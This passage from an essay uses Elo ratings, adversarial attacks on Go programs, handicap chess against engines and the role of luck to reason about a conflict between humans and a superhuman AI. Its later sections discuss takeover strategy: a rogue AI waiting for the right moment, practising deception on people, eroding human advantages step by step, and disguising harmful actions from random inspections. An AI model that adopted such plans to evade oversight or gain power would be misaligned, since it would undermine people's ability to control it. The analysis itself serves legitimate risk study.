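All of these estimates assume that odds multiply along a chain. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which they don't. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. If they play one another equally often, each wins half their games, so they all get the same rating. The formula then gives each player a 50% chance in every pairing, even though the winner is certain.

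The formula can also fail in a game without any such cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players with a clear ranking. In one version with numbers, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player, since A usually beats both of the others, and the game is transitive.

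Multiplying the odds goes wrong at once. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1 and B's odds against C are 19 to 1, so A should beat C at 28.5 to 1, or 97% of the time. The true figure is 60%. Ratings fitted to all three pairings, with each pair playing equally often, give these forecasts:

| Pairing | First player's actual score | Forecast from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 44% |
| A against C | 60% | 76% |
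| B against C | 95% | 79% |

All three forecasts are wrong, and the first has the wrong favourite. B's heavy wins over C raise B's rating 39 points above A's, even though A usually beats B.

The ratings also change with the schedule. With C's rating set to zero, these are the ratings that the same three players would settle at:

| Who plays whom | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone equally | 196 | 235 | 0 |
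| Only A–B and B–C | 582 | 512 | 0 |
| Only A–C and B–C | 70 | 512 | 0 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 70 | 0 | 0 |

A's lead over C is 70 points or 582, depending on whether they play each other or are only compared through B. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the odds fail to multiply, at least two schedules will give the same players different final ratings. Each schedule still produces a single stable set of ratings, so a reader can't tell from the ratings alone that another schedule would have changed them.

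The same thing can happen when one kind of opponent or task is too common. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that compares AI models on questions submitted by users. Someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar questions that the model is known to answer well.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency. The difference in strength is multiplied by both players' consistency, so the same difference can mean near-certain victory for one pair and a close match for another. They fitted this model to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a video game of economic and military strategy. Among chess players who had met often enough for reliable estimates, they found a clear ranking without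 cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. StarCraft was less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

A StarCraft player has to build an economy, scout and choose an army without seeing everything the opponent is doing. If real conflict is more like StarCraft than chess in this respect, a single rating for each side will predict the winner less well than it does in chess.

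*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argues that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, so cycles should matter less among the strongest players. Height on the spinning top represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many different strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where a player can do well with a style that troubles only some opponents. It narrows towards the tip, where only strategies that are good against nearly everything remain. If this is right, a superhuman player should rarely lose to a much weaker one with an odd style.

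### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go. In Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture stones by surrounding them. The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. When KataGo played without searching ahead, it tended to pass too early, and the first attacker exploited this to end the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games. A simple fix to KataGo stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new attacker against the fixed version.

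The new attacker found a different weakness. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo doesn't detect the threat to the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be much stronger than any human. With far more search, about ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

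The attacker is otherwise bad at Go. After more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it comfortably. Yet its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, which is more than 600 points above the best human's. The formula therefore predicts that the world's best Go player would score less than one point in a thousand games against the attacker.

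A person can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

A rating reflects a player's average performance against the opponents it usually meets. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and it played superbly against itself, similar programs and people who played normal Go. None of those opponents had tried to build this kind of trap, so its rating gave almost no indication of how it would do against one that did.

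In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against such attacks. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the updated program held up well against the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. The researchers then put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program learned to resist it. The final attacker won 42% of its games against the final program. The researchers also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. All three programs examined about 65,000 positions per move.

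The defences did make attacks harder. The program that went through nine rounds could beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker won 81% of games when the program searched lightly, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trap that differed in ways a human player would easily handle, so the program had learned to avoid particular traps without learning what they had in common.

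Later work has looked for such weaknesses in other games and with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that searches for situations in which a game-playing program makes mistakes, without training an attacker. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that two card-game programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. This finding rests on a single training run for each program, but it fits the Go results. Even an accurate measurement of how two players do against each other can miss a large difference in how easily a determined opponent could beat them.

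### A million practice games

People couldn't count on finding a similar trick against a superhuman AI. The attacker that beat KataGo needed about a million training games, which would take 115 years of continuous play at an hour each. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. It could also feed any position into KataGo's neural network to see how KataGo would respond.

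Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against fixed versions of KataGo, which did not learn from their defeats and would fall for the same trap every time. When KataGo's developer later included the trap in less than one in a thousand of its training games, the original attacker's win rate gradually collapsed. The attacker needed much more training to win again, and even then it won less than half its games. An AI that could notice why it was losing and change its play would be a much harder target.

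In a conflict, humanity might get only one attempt, against an opponent that was learning at the same time, so any practice would have to happen beforehand. A company that builds an AI can run copies of it and look for weaknesses before giving it any power, and a weakness found in one system may work against another. Pelrine's wins show that people can use a known weakness without repeating the million games it took to find it. The attacker itself did less well against other systems, winning only 6.1% of games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another, though even the best human players almost never beat either.

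The AI might also practise. It could test ways of deceiving or persuading people on many individuals, or on a model of human behaviour, and human weaknesses are hard to fix. The advantage seen in the Go results therefore goes to whichever side can study the other more closely before the contest starts, which need not be the weaker side.

Ordinary play can also miss weaknesses that a deliberate search finds. Go enthusiasts and professionals had trained with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring trap before a program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses discovered it.

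## How large a head start cancels a rating gap

In nearly all the games behind these ratings, the two sides started with equal forces. In a material handicap game, the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the first move. Chess players call this playing at odds, which is why "odds" appears in several titles below. Handicap games are probably the best evidence on whether resources can make up for a lack of skill, because the head start and the rating gap are both large and roughly known.

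### A price in rating points

The simplest model treats the missing pieces as a fixed number of rating points, H, and subtracts them from the rating gap:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400))

If H equals D, each side should score 50%. A player who is 600 points stronger and gives up a piece worth 1,000 points becomes a 400-point underdog, with an expected score of 9%.

The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used this kind of sum to estimate how well a superhuman chess program would play without its queen. It put DeepMind's AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 points, a figure from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and developer of the chess program Komodo. Counting the queen as ten pawns lowers the program's rating by 2,000 points, to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win almost every game, and the essay concluded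 that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

But a piece doesn't have a fixed price in rating points. titotal quotes Kaufman's own estimates of which players would be evenly matched if the stronger one gave up a knight:

| Stronger player, without a knight | Evenly matched opponent | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
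| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |

Kaufman thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points between average eight-year-olds, but around 1,000 when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master (the title below grandmaster).

Kaufman's explanation is that weak players lose pieces by accident. In a children's game each side may lose several, so an extra knight at the start is only one of many changes in material. A master rarely loses a piece for nothing, and will usually still have the extra knight when the game is decided. So H depends on how well the player with the head start can keep it, and a figure measured between one pair of players can be badly wrong for another.

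### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, rated about 1100, tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up to make the game even. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. With two bishops missing, the results alternated: loss, win, loss, win. A missing rook was not nearly enough. It took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. titotal also tried a few games against Stockfish without a knight and lost them all.

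The formula turns these scores into rough values for H, taking the gap as 2,449 points:

| Missing from Stockfish | titotal's score | Stockfish's performance rating | Implied H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | about 90% | about 720 | about 2,830 |
| Two bishops | 50% | about 1100 | about 2,450 |
| Rook | about 3% | about 1700 | about 1,850 |

The last column depends on Stockfish's uncertain rating of 3549, but the differences between the rows don't. Removing a queen instead of a rook changed the result by almost 1,000 points.

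By the usual piece values, a rook is worth 5 pawns and two bishops are worth 6, yet those two handicaps differ by some 600 rating points. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in a corner, behind its own pawns, and does little until late in the game. Until then the amateur is in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time the rook comes out, Stockfish has usually won back most of the material it gave up.

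titotal won with the extra queen by playing safe and exchanging pieces at every chance. At the start the amateur has 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, which is 30% more. If they exchange all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, which is 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

titotal uses the result against Robert Miles's claim that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. The same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish beats an amateur without its queen, and it didn't. titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome, while admitting that the experiment says very little about how large it would have to be in a conflict with an AI.

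### Grandmasters with an extra knight

In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against Komodo, which started without a knight. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that Komodo was about 900 points stronger, which would give it an expected score of 99.5% in an ordinary game. Smerdon won 5–1. At face value, this makes the knight worth about 1,180 points, reasonably close to Kaufman's 1,000, though six games are too few for a very precise estimate.

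Smerdon lost the first game after blundering back the extra piece in the opening. From then on he tried to simplify the position "at all costs", even when a stronger move was available, and gave up pawns to trade queens. On the second day he used an opening that blocks the centre with pawns, which limits tactics and makes knights more useful than bishops.

Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, reports that many experts, including grandmasters, had expected Smerdon to lose heavily. In a survey before the match, about three quarters of respondents predicted a clear win for the computer, and hardly anyone predicted a close match. Smerdon suspects that people found it hard to compare two overwhelming and opposite advantages, so they picked one and ignored the other.

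The formula suggests they should have been much less confident. With D at 900, Komodo's expected score would be 85% if a knight were worth 600 points and 15% if it were worth 1,200. Both values for the knight were plausible beforehand. When a forecast depends on the difference between two large numbers, a modest error in either can change which side is the clear favourite.

David Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated 2688, had a similar success in March 2024 against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods. Leela again played without a knight, and Navara won 7–3, this time at blitz, with a few minutes for each player. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand. He set himself simple rules, such as keeping his king safe, exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet. Leela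 had done much better the previous month, scoring 92% over 551 blitz games without the same knight against online players with an average rating of 2389.

### Learning to play from behind

Neither Komodo nor the Stockfish that titotal faced was built to play with a handicap. Both choose the best move against an opponent who also plays the best moves. Without a queen, they rate every move as losing, and that rating gives little reason to choose a line in which a person would probably go wrong.

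Leela's developers first added a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The version that Navara beat used this setting. According to Sadler, it favored tension over sound moves and, when already a knight down, would sacrifice pawns to keep the opponent's pieces cramped.

The developers then trained a neural network specifically for handicap games. It learned from games in which Leela started without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new version played 18 rapid games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. Smerdon had scored 83% against Komodo, and this time the engine scored 83% against the grandmaster. If the two grandmasters were about equally strong and the conditions comparable, engines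 had improved at handicap play by some 560 rating points in four and a half years.

Leela's search also had to change. Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and it revisits the branches that have turned out best for the side to move. The longer it searches, the more the opponent's replies in the tree resemble the moves Leela itself would choose. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that this made longer searches harmful in handicap games. When Leela played without a queen, its win rate against a fixed opponent peaked at a fairly short search and then fell.

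Joshi's remedy changes only the opponent's turns. The search explores the opponent's replies normally for a set number of visits, and then freezes the proportions. From that point on:

chance of exploring a reply = visits to that reply before the freeze / all visits before the freeze

Suppose Leela can set a trap that gives it an 80% chance of winning if the opponent makes the natural reply, but only 10% if the opponent finds the correct one. A quiet alternative gives 20% whatever the opponent does. An ordinary search soon finds the correct reply, sends nearly all its later visits there, values the trap at close to 10% and chooses the quiet move. If the search instead froze the opponent's replies after 10 visits, 6 of them to the natural reply, the trap would keep a value of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%, and Leela would set it. All later computation would go into Leela's own moves, so the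 modelled opponent would stay as fallible as it was at the start.

| Positions searched per move | Win rate without a queen, ordinary search | Win rate without a queen, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points.

The other part of the method is to avoid exchanges, for the same reason titotal sought them. Kaufman, the grandmaster who now runs and tunes the Leela handicap programs, remarks in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Sadler noticed that Leela would still exchange a piece if that left the opponent's remaining pieces with nothing to do.

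Some of the program's choices look wrong but make sense against a human opponent. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman replied to Brunetti (2024) and defended Leela's choice to allow a forced checkmate rather than give up a rook. Giving up the rook would have been as good as resigning, while even a grandmaster might overlook the checkmate.

In the Go experiments, a weak program beat a superhuman one by studying it, whereas here the stronger side studied the weaker. It didn't need many games against grandmasters because it could practise against a program that imitated them. Kaufman sees little difference between giving a handicap to a human rated 2500 and to a human-like program of equal strength. Most of the gain came from learning what mistakes people make, so it would hardly show up in Leela's rating for ordinary chess. D, which is measured in games with equal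 forces, is therefore a poor guide to how well a program will play when it starts at a disadvantage.

### The matches of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura played 16 blitz games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13 (Guier and Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He did much better than his peers. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win.

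About two months later Nakamura played Leela again, with Leela missing a rook. He expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but lost 9.5–4.5. His scores correspond to a rating deficit of about 340 points in the knight match and 130 in the rook match, so removing a rook instead of a knight was worth only about 200 points to him. Leela ran on somewhat faster hardware in the rook match, and Nakamura had the first move in eight of the 14 games. A match at an even faster time control, with Leela missing its queen, ended in a draw.

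In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes a game and no extra time per move. Kaufman therefore added one second per move, but nine international masters and several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, then won 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on the first day.

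The games Leela lost lasted more than 70 moves on average. It steered towards blocked positions in which the opponent had to give back material to make progress, and players who had given back enough to be only a piece ahead often failed to win the endgame. Draws were fairly easy to get because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was still far behind, but they didn't help anyone win the prize. A new challenge, with Leela missing both knights, opened on 21 March.

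In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington and Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz proves little, because players with seconds left easily make blind errors. Kaufman agrees that errors are more frequent and larger in fast games, and that a player given a full queen usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. He thinks losses at smaller handicaps come partly from blunders and partly from many small errors. He also doubts that blunders are easy to separate from good play by the opponent, because a player who has spent most of the clock solving problems is more likely to overlook something at the end.

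### What more time is worth

The best test of Whittington's objection had taken place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Strong club players and masters played 31 games against Leela, which started without a rook, and they earned prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, handling up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

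The opponents had an average rating of 2166, so Leela's performance rating was 2321. Most of them were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make the true figure higher. In blitz games with the same handicap against members of the world's top 50, Leela's performance rating was 2909:

| Time per player | Average opponent | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
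|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The extra time was worth nearly 600 points to the human side, though some of that may come from how the two groups differed. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to make the handicap fair, so it often allows an early draw if the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept. Against the masters in Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417, which cuts the estimate to about 490 points.

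A figure in this range also fits Kaufman's estimate, made after Nakamura's knight match, that tripling a human's time is worth roughly 200 points. Over 60 moves, the Jerusalem players had 120 minutes each and the blitz players had five, a ratio of 24. That is nearly three triplings, or about 580 points.

Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* noted in early 2024 that extra time helps the weaker player far more than the side giving the handicap. So anyone who can beat the program at long time limits has some shorter limit at which the match would be even. Navara, for example, won the first two games of his match easily at five minutes plus three seconds a move. He then chose to shorten the time limit to make the games more interesting, and both his losses came after that.

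Even with enough time, a human had to play very accurately to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90% despite starting with an extra rook.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at classical time limits, Leela playing without a rook is now evenly matched with an opponent rated about 2400, and without a knight, with one rated about 2600. The knight figure is less certain. The veteran grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a classical match against Leela without a knight in January 2025, but narrowly enough that Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, called beating grandmasters this way a realistic near-term goal. For two missing knights, the break-even rating is probably closer to 2000. Removing the second knight would then lower the break-even rating by about 600 points, which matches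 Kaufman's older figure for a 2400-rated player.

### How far off the estimates were

In titotal's games, Stockfish without its queen played at about 720, well below the 1500 that the essay on forecasting had estimated for AlphaZero. Leela soon passed that estimate, and in early 2024 its version for queen handicaps played at about 1800 in rapid games on the chess site Lichess. titotal's rapid rating there was 1600. At those ratings, titotal with an extra queen would be expected to score 24% against Leela, compared with about 90% against Stockfish.

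Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that in March and April 2025, a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even against Leela when Leela played without its queen and moved first. For titotal, whose Lichess blitz rating was 1200, the formula gives an expected score of about 1 in 8,000, though it is unreliable at gaps this large. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* says that in December 2025 the program had a larger network that was about 50 points stronger against other programs.

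These figures call for caution because Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE's, and rapid and blitz ratings are separate scales. Casual online games are also a distorted sample, because people choose how often and how seriously they play. One player on a 2025 list had played 4,901 games against the version without a queen. But the later results, from games with prizes and known opponents, support the same conclusion.

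The estimate of 1500 was too low, by an amount that depends on the time limit. In blitz, a human now needs to be close to an international master to break even against Leela without its queen, so the estimate was low by perhaps 800 or 900 points. If a classical time limit lowers Leela's playing level by about 600 points, as it did when Leela was missing a rook, Leela without its queen would play at around 1800. A 2500-rated grandmaster with two hours should still win nearly every game, as the essay predicted.

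titotal's main conclusion therefore holds. With a large enough handicap, no amount of skill will do, and in chess this must be so, because a player with an extra queen who makes no serious errors can't lose. What a program can win back is limited by its opponent's mistakes. But nobody could have said from ordinary ratings where the limit lay. In 2020 most forecasters overestimated Komodo, which they expected to win even without a knight. Five years later Nakamura underestimated Leela, which beat him without a rook. The price of a queen also changed by well over a thousand points for an amateur while the rules, the pieces and the amateur stayed the same.

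### What would count as an extra queen

In a conflict with an AI, humans would at first hold most of the material, including the armies, the power stations, the money and the AI's data centers. titotal thinks a decisive advantage would have to be far greater than having 30% more people, since generals have often beaten larger forces. Being able to cut off the AI's electricity or destroy its servers might be enough, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile already heading for a server farm. One reader replied that the AI might launch the missile instead, leaving people no time to think.

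The chess results suggest why counting resources could mislead. A resource has to come into play before the contest is decided, and an army that takes weeks to identify its enemy may come into play too late, like titotal's rook in the corner. The side that holds a resource must also know how to use it. Children get little from an extra knight, and nobody has practice at fighting a superhuman AI. If events moved at a machine's pace, people would also have little time to work out how to use their advantage, as in blitz chess.

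People might also copy Smerdon and Navara, who won by closing the position and removing complications, accepting small losses as they did so. The equivalent might be to limit what an AI system can reach, so that it has fewer ways to create problems. These limits would also make the system less useful, a loss comparable to Smerdon's pawns.

In chess, the head start is fixed before the first move, and this is the hardest feature to carry over to other conflicts. Apart from pawns that promote, neither side gets new pieces, and no piece changes sides. Outside chess, people can shrink H long before any conflict by giving an AI money to manage, machines to run and work that they then forget how to do themselves. At the same time, D would grow if the AI kept improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 800 and H is 1,000, so the AI's expected score is 24%. If D then rises by 200 and H falls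 by 200, its expected score becomes 76%. This could happen through a series of changes, each too small to attract much attention.

The timing of a conflict therefore matters a lot, and a capable AI would have reason to wait. Even if people discovered a rogue AI early, their head start might not be enough. Another reader pointed out that strategy video games often give their computer players vast extra resources at the higher difficulty levels, and that good human players reliably beat them anyway. But the human players can usually restart after a defeat, and they have learned the habits of an opponent that never changes.

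People could also reduce D with the help of an AI they could control, even if it were weaker than the rogue one. In the example above, after the shift, narrowing the gap from 1,000 points to 600 would bring the rogue AI's expected score back down from 76% to 24%, provided that people still held the resources that made up H.

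## Chance, hidden information and the limits of prediction

A handicap changes what the two sides start with, while luck and hidden information can affect a contest at any point. A short formula gives the effect of luck on a rating gap. The effect of hidden information is harder to judge, because it can help the weaker side through surprise or the stronger side through deception.

### How luck shrinks a gap

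Suppose a coin flip decides a share q of all games and skill decides the rest. If E is the stronger side's expected score in the games that skill decides, then over all games:

expected score = q/2 + (1 − q)E

With a gap of 800 points, the stronger side's expected score, E, is 0.99. If a coin flip decides three games in four, its expected score falls to 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.99, or 0.62. In a game without luck, a gap of 87 points would give the same score.

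| Share of games left to the coin | A 200-point gap counts as | An 800-point gap counts as | An unlimited gap counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 176 | 481 | 512 |
| 25% | 143 | 327 | 338 |
| 50% | 92 | 186 | 191 |
| 75% | 45 | 87 | 89 |

Luck shrinks large rating gaps more than small ones, and it limits how far ahead skill can put a player. If a coin flip decides three games in four, a player who wins all the others scores 62.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 89 points. A player who would be 800 points ahead without the coin flips is 87 points ahead with them, so getting even better could add only about 2 points.

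Even a little luck greatly changes the most extreme forecasts. If a coin flip decided one game in a thousand, titotal's expected score against Stockfish would rise from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 2,000, and it would hardly matter whether the logistic or the normal curve was right about the other 999. A forecast of near-certain victory in a real conflict therefore depends mostly on how rarely accidents decide such conflicts, which ratings don't measure.

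No amount of skill can overcome the coin, but luck can also work like Elo's good and bad days, as noise in each side's performance that a large enough lead can overcome. On the normal curve, enough noise to cut an 800-point favourite's score to 62% would still let a favourite with a lead of about 6,000 points score 99%. Which model fits depends on the accident. A better admiral might have prepared for a storm that scatters a fleet, while an asteroid would ruin both sides' plans however good they were.

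The two sides also have some control over how much luck affects the result. A player who expects to win 1% of ordinary games should agree to settle a game by coin flip, and the opponent should refuse. An AI that could choose when to start a conflict would have a further reason to wait until few accidents could upset its plan. People who thought they were losing would have reason to take wild risks.

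### How much of a game is luck

In *Skat and Poker* (Heidelberg University, 2020), a team of economists tried to measure luck in real games by calculating Elo-style ratings from more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, a German card game. In a game of pure chance, everyone would end up with much the same rating, so a wide spread of ratings is a sign of skill.

The standard deviation of the ratings was over 170 points in chess and at most 30 in poker and skat. To create a benchmark for a game that is half luck, the economists replaced every other chess game in their data with a coin toss, which lowered the standard deviation to 45. By this measure, Go involves even more skill than chess, while poker and skat are both more than half luck, although German courts class poker as a game of chance and skat as a game of skill.

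A chess player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent has an expected score of about 73%, and a poker player about 54%. The poker player's advantage shows up only over about a hundred games.

The coin-flip formula predicts that leaving half the games to a coin would reduce a gap of 170 points to about 80, not 45. The difference may arise because ratings also take longer to spread out when results are noisy.

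A narrow spread may also occur because the players are much alike. If all poker players made the same mistakes, their ratings would bunch together, even though someone who avoided those mistakes could win a lot of money from them. The 30-point spread is among the people who played, and a program could be much further ahead of them than they are of one another.

### A strategy that no opponent can beat

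In some games a weak player can prevent a strong one from gaining any advantage. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random, each with a probability of one third, will on average win, draw and lose equally often whatever the opponent does. A superintelligence and a child would therefore both average 50% against that player.

This is a simple case of the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. If A and B each have a finite number of strategies and may choose among them at random, there is a number v, called the value of the game, such that:

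- A has a strategy that wins at least v on average, whatever B does.
- B has a strategy that loses at most v on average, whatever A does.

These are equilibrium strategies. If the game is symmetric, v is zero, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, no matter how skilled the opponent is.

The theorem also covers bluffing, as a very small version of poker shows. Two players put one chip each into the pot. The first looks at a card that wins half the time, and may then bet two more chips. If the first player bets, the second, who cannot see the card, either matches the bet or gives up the pot. Otherwise, the card decides who takes the pot.

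The second player's equilibrium strategy is to match half of all bets at random. A bluff then wins one chip half the time and loses three the other half, for an average loss of one chip, the same as not bluffing with a losing card. A bet on a winning card wins one chip or three, so two on average. The first player therefore makes at most half a chip per hand on average, regardless of when they bluff. If the players swap roles after each hand, a player who uses the equilibrium strategy in both roles will at least break even on average.

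Departing from equilibrium hurts a player only if the opponent notices. A second player who matched just a quarter of the bets would lose three quarters of a chip per hand to someone who bluffed every time. A cleverer opponent makes money by finding such departures. But equilibrium play may let an opponent's mistakes go unpunished. Someone who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors scores only 50% even against an opponent who always plays rock.

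The guarantee rarely helps people in larger games, because they cannot work out the strategy. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,326 possible starting hands for Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, and more than 10^33 possible arrangements for Stratego, a board game in which two armies hide the ranks of their pieces. Chess has an equilibrium strategy too, but nobody knows it. Anyone who did could never do worse against Stockfish than the result of perfect play by both sides. In large games, programs have come closer to equilibrium play than people have, so in practice the guarantee mostly protects the stronger side.

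People may be able to use chance to their advantage where they can limit a contest to a few options. Suppose an inspector rolls dice to choose one in ten of an AI's actions for examination. The AI cannot predict the roll, so any particular harmful action has a 10% chance of being examined. But the inspector also has to recognise the action as harmful, and the AI has many more options for disguising it.

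### Programs that bluff

Hidden cards held back poker programs for a long time. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing AI, the breakthrough came when the programs DeepStack and Libratus beat some of the strongest players one-on-one. Pluribus later beat top players in six-player games.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, the computer scientists who built Libratus, tested it in January 2017 over 120,000 hands against four professionals. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two compulsory bets). Each night the program worked out better replies to bet sizes the professionals had been using, so they had little time to exploit a weakness. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, won about 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.025. That margin was only about twice the standard error, even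 though Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes some of the luck from the results. Pluribus had no minimax guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't extend to six players.

Stratego took longer to master. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece reveals its rank only when it fights. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games against expert players online, but Sokota and colleagues judge that the best humans were still better, despite years of work and millions of dollars of computing.

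Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. One neural network learned to choose moves and predict results by playing against itself. Another could be trained to guess the opponent's hidden pieces because their true arrangement is known in self-play. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each, and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best.

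Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it, much as the attacker had done against KataGo. He won one of the 20 games, and visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of 40 games against the program.

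*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays a faster kind of game, an online strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. The program was trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players.

| Program and opponent | Result | Score | Equivalent rating gap |
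|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash, online Stratego experts | 84% of 50 games | 84% | 288 |
| Ataraxos, Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | 85% | 301 |
| Ataraxos, championship visitors | 38 wins, 2 losses | 95% | 512 |
| Generals.io program, one top player | 189 wins, 67 losses | 74% | 180 |
| Generals.io program, the other top player | 32 wins, 18 losses | 64% | 100 |

DeepNash and Ataraxos have almost the same figure in the first two rows only because DeepNash faced weaker opponents. With only twenty games, the true gap between Ataraxos and Niemeijer could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 600 points, even if the games are treated as independent. A gap of 600 would still be well below the 988 points that separate Stockfish from Carlsen on their respective lists. Programs have therefore overtaken the best people in games with hidden information, but people still win individual games, which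 almost never happens in chess.

### Who gains when things are hidden

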